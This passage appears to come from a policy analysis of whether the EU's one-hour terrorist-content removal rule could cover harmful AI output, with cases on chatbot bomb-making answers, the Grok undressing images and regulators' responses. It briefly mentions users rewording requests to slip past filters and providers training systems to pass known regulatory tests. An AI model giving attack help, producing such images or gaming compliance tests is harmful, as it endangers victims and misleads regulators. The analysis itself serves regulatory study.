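The proposal leaves open who would decide the challenge, how quickly, and whether the post would stay online in the meantime. A host hostile to the authorities could contest every order to gain time, so the exception would need a short deadline and probably should not cover attack footage or imminent threats. The exception would also do little for users of small hosts that defer to the authorities. For them, two of the agency's other suggestions may matter more: independent oversight before an authority issues an order, and a duty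 on hosts to tell uploaders, without being asked, why a post was removed and how to challenge the removal.

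## Can a one-hour duty work for harmful outputs of AI systems?

A removal order gives the exact web address of a stored item and goes to the company that shows the item to the public. AI output can fit this procedure perfectly or not at all, depending on where it ends up. No author or official appears to have proposed the one-hour rule as a model for AI, even among those who want stricter EU rules for chatbots, so the comparison must rely on the legal texts.

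### A propaganda video on a social platform

Suppose someone uses an AI video generator to make a recruitment film for Islamic State and uploads it to a social network. Article 2(7) of the Regulation defines terrorist content by what the material does, regardless of how it was made, so the film counts if it solicits people to join a terrorist group. The network hosts the film at a web address where anyone can watch it. An authority can therefore order the network to remove it, with the same one-hour deadline as for a film shot with a camera.

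The order does not affect the company that runs the video generator, since it did not publish the film. The user can generate a second version with a different voice and background and upload that. According to the European Commission's counter-terrorism agenda, *ProtectEU* (2026), Europol plans a shared database of hashes, digital fingerprints that let hosts recognise material others have already removed. This should help against copies, but much less against a newly generated film, which may not match anything in the database.

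Some AI-made propaganda may also be too subtle to qualify for a removal order. Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) argue in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* that AI-generated extremist content stays below existing moderation thresholds, many of which focus on obvious names and slogans, attack planning or clear incitement. An authority that stretched the definition of terrorist content to cover such material would increase the risk of removing lawful speech.

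### A chatbot's answer to one user

A chatbot might give a usable answer to a teenager who asks how to build a bomb. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. In one attack, in May 2025, a 16-year-old in Finland stabbed three classmates after reportedly using ChatGPT to discuss his approach and develop a manifesto. Kaun (2026) uses this case in *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks* to argue for regulating chatbots under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's general law on illegal content and platform risks.

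An authority would want to send its order to the chatbot's provider, but it is doubtful whether the provider is a host. Under the EU's definition, a host stores information "provided by and at the request of" a user. The teenager provided the question, but the company's model wrote the answer. Kaun, who works for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, argues that chatbots count as hosts under the DSA because they store users' prompts. This reading is reasonable for the prompts but less convincing for the answers, which are what an authority would want to remove.

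Even if the provider is a host, the Regulation covers only material available to the public. A private answer reaches one person, so an authority could not validly order its removal. Kaun accepts that, under the DSA, chatbots similarly cannot qualify as online platforms, the category with the strongest protections for users, because they do not disseminate information to the public.

Lawmakers could extend the Regulation to private answers, but removal orders would achieve little. Authorities find terrorist content mainly by searching services they can access, and they cannot browse other people's conversations with a chatbot. By the time the police found the answer, perhaps on a seized phone, the teenager would already have read it. Deleting the saved conversation would not stop the chatbot from giving the next person the same instructions.

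It would also be hard to decide which answers are illegal, because that depends on the purpose of the instructions. When someone publishes a bomb-making manual, an authority can consider who published it and for what audience. But a chatbot may give the same text to a chemistry student and an attacker, and the authority could infer their intent only from the rest of the conversation, if at all.

A different duty in the Regulation fits this case better, because alerting the authorities would do more to protect the victims than deleting the conversation. Hosts must promptly inform the authorities of terrorist content that involves an imminent threat to life, although they do not have to search for it. The DSA has a similar duty for hosts that become aware of a suspected crime threatening someone's life. If Kaun is right that chatbots are hosts under the DSA, their providers may already have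 to alert the police when they learn that a user is planning an attack.

### A model on the user's own computer

The teenager could instead download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it at home. It might give the same answer, but no company would store the conversation and the developer would probably never learn of it. Authorities would have nobody to send an order to, and again nothing would be disseminated to the public.

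An authority might send a removal order to the website that offers the model for download. That site could well be a host, since it stores a file that a user uploaded and makes it available to everyone. But the file consists of numerical parameters, and it is hard to argue that these in themselves incite terrorism or give instructions. The argument would be stronger for a model that someone had trained on attack manuals and advertised for that purpose. Even then, an order would only stop further downloads from that site, and people who already had the model could still use and share it.

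### Publicly shared conversations

Some chatbots let users turn a conversation into a web page with its own link. The provider stores the page at the user's request, and an authority can put its address in a removal order. The model wrote the answers, but the user chose to publish them, which makes it easier to treat the user as the source.

Whether the page is public depends on who can find it. Under recital 14, a page is public if users in general can easily access it, even if nobody does. A page that appears in search results meets this test, as does one whose link the user posts on an open forum. A link sent to one friend is closer to a private message, which the Regulation excludes, but anyone who obtains the link can open it, and the Regulation does not settle that case. Where the page is clearly public, the one-hour rule could probably work without amendment, because the provider only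 has to disable a link.

### What could an authority order instead of removal?

If there is nothing useful to remove, an authority would have to order a change to the service. It could tell the provider to block a type of request, suspend the user's account, or withdraw a feature or the whole model.

A provider may be able to add a filter for certain requests within hours, although retraining the model takes longer. Users can often get round such a filter by rewording their request, and ICCT cites research on extremists who exchange tips on how to do this. A mistaken block would also do more harm than a mistaken removal order, which hides only one post. A block on questions about explosives could affect every chemist, journalist and novelist who uses the service. Unlike the uploader of a removed post, most of them would not know that an authority was responsible for the block.

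It is also unclear what would count as compliance. After a removal order, an authority can open the web address and see whether the video is gone. It cannot check a block on an AI system's output in the same way, because someone may find a wording that gets around it the next day. A one-hour deadline would need a compliance test, such as refusing a fixed set of requests, but a system could pass and still answer other versions of those requests.

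Suspending an account suits a one-hour deadline better, since a provider can do it in minutes. But suspension does not change the chatbot, and the user can open another account, switch to a competitor or download a model. If the authority is wrong, only one person is affected, but that person loses the whole service, perhaps including saved work. An authority should therefore need more evidence of the user's intentions than a single ambiguous question.

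Withdrawing a feature can also be quick, and it is the surest way to stop the output from recurring on that service in another form. But it blocks more lawful use than any other measure, because everyone loses the feature. Withdrawing a whole model could disable products that other businesses have built on it. The developer of a downloadable model can stop distributing it but cannot recall existing copies.

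### The Grok images

In early 2026 regulators had to deal with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which was producing illegal images on a large scale. Users were asking it to undress people in photographs, and its account on the social network X was publishing the results. Some of the images showed children. The one-hour rule did not apply because this was not terrorist content, but the case is a good test of how well item-by-item orders would work for AI output.

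Removal orders would have been far too slow. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly. Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026) cites an estimate of up to 6,700 undressed images an hour. At that rate, the number of images Grok produced in about half an hour equalled the number of removal orders EU authorities issued in more than three years. One order can cover several items and the estimate is an upper limit, but no authority could have assessed even a small part of this output image by image.

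The main events took three weeks:

- About 5 January: Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026).
- 12 January: Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation.
- 14 January: X announced that the Grok account could no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing. It also announced blocks on generating such images in places where they are illegal, as RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* reports.
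- 15 January: Ofcom welcomed the change but continued its investigation.
- 26 January: the European Commission opened an investigation under the DSA into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of Grok, according to Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*.

X had first limited the tool to paying subscribers and went further only under pressure from European regulators, according to a press report republished in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*. Reuters (2026) reported that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily banned Grok. Two days after the restriction of 14 January, Tsimitakis (2026), in *X Restricts AI Image Tools After EU Pressure Over Sexualised Deepfakes*, cited reports that people could still use the function in other applications.

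X restricted the feature about nine days after Ofcom first contacted it, without a removal order for each image. Even at a tenth of its estimated peak rate, Grok would have made about 145,000 images in those nine days. An order on 5 January to suspend image editing within an hour could have prevented many of these, though it would also have blocked some harmless editing. This case supports a short deadline better than any single chatbot answer does, because the harm was visible and one feature was causing it. But a regulator would need the power to switch off a feature before finishing its investigation.

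### Would specific measures work better?

Exposed hosts must take specific measures that cover the whole service, so these measures suit chatbots better than orders about single items do. A chatbot provider could filter requests, employ specialists or let users report dangerous answers. Czerwinsky and Macdonald recommend that developers test their models on the language and symbols of particular extremist movements, publish information about the tests and exchange warnings with social platforms. These steps could all serve as specific measures.

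Authorities would have to identify exposed hosts differently. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, relied on final removal orders for its 2024 decisions, according to its *Determination made under Terrorist Content Online Regulation (TCOR)*, but the provider of a chatbot whose answers stay private would never receive any. A similar law for AI could use police evidence or test results instead. When Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related prompts to 27 AI models, a third gave answers that the testers considered helpful to terrorists, ICCT notes.

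Tests would also help a regulator prove that an AI provider has done too little, which the Dutch authority struggles to do with hosting platforms. The regulator could put the same requests to a chatbot before and after the provider took measures, and compare the answers. The provider might train its system to pass a familiar test, so the regulator would have to keep some of the requests secret and change them regularly.

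The ban on requiring automated tools would be harder to keep. A chatbot provider can hardly prevent harmful answers without automated checks, because its staff cannot read every conversation before the chatbot replies. A filter that only refuses requests interferes little with privacy, but a system that flags conversations for staff or the police interferes much more, because people tell chatbots things they would never post in public. Legislators who extended specific measures to AI would have to state which of these they required.

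### Removal deadlines and reporting deadlines

Several newer laws also set deadlines that affect AI companies, some for removing content and others for reporting incidents. India's amended rules for online intermediaries and the US TAKE IT DOWN Act require companies to remove content. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require developers of the most advanced models to report incidents. The EU AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines.

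| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU one-hour rule | 1 hour | An authority's order | Remove or block terrorist content |
| India's 2026 rules | 3 hours | A court or government order | Remove or block unlawful content |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | 48 hours | A valid request from the person shown or their representative | Remove intimate images, including AI-made ones |
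| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The company learns of a safety incident | Report it |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | The company discovers a critical safety incident | Report it |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The company learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | Send a first report |

The American removal deadline is longer for a good reason. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform acts on a private person's request and has to decide for itself whether the request is valid, while under the EU and Indian rules a public body has already made the decision.

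New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is a different duty from the EU's one-hour removal deadline, not a more lenient version of it, because a company can report an incident on time while the harmful output continues. New York's deadline also depends on what the company knows, so a developer that is slow to notice an incident gets more time. A mistaken report creates little more than paperwork, so it does less harm than a mistaken removal, which takes lawful speech offline.

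Reports are useful because they can lead regulators to demand changes to a system. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and how the companies had changed their practices. In an open letter, several civil society groups urged EU leaders to follow up such requests with every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

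### The EU's own choices

The EU has so far chosen duties for chatbots that apply to the whole service. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). This category covers search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2026) had argued that ChatGPT belonged in it because the law should classify services by what they do, even if they write answers instead of listing links. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts and can also search the web, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

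OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must assess and reduce the systemic risks from ChatGPT's design and use, and pay for independent audits every year. These duties resemble specific measures more than removal orders, and the DSA sets no fixed deadline for removal. Before the designation, Kaun warned that search-engine status would cover only the part of a chatbot that searches the internet. On that reading, bomb-making instructions that the model wrote without searching could fall outside the rules. Kaun wants the EU to create a separate category for chatbots that does not depend on public dissemination.

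The EU went further with "nudification" systems, which create sexual images of real people without their consent, and banned the tools themselves. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material, as INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) explains. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps comes into force* (2026). The Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that "removing content after the harm is done" was not nearly enough.

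A ban is easy to defend for an app with almost no lawful use, but it would be a poor response to a general chatbot that millions of people use for ordinary purposes and a few use to plan attacks. In its February 2026 agenda, the Commission acknowledged that people use generative AI to write attack manuals, and it promised to consider strengthening the one-hour Regulation. For chatbots, however, it pointed to the AI Act, which bans systems that manipulate users into committing terrorist offences. That ban does not obviously cover a chatbot that answers a question from someone who has already decided to attack.
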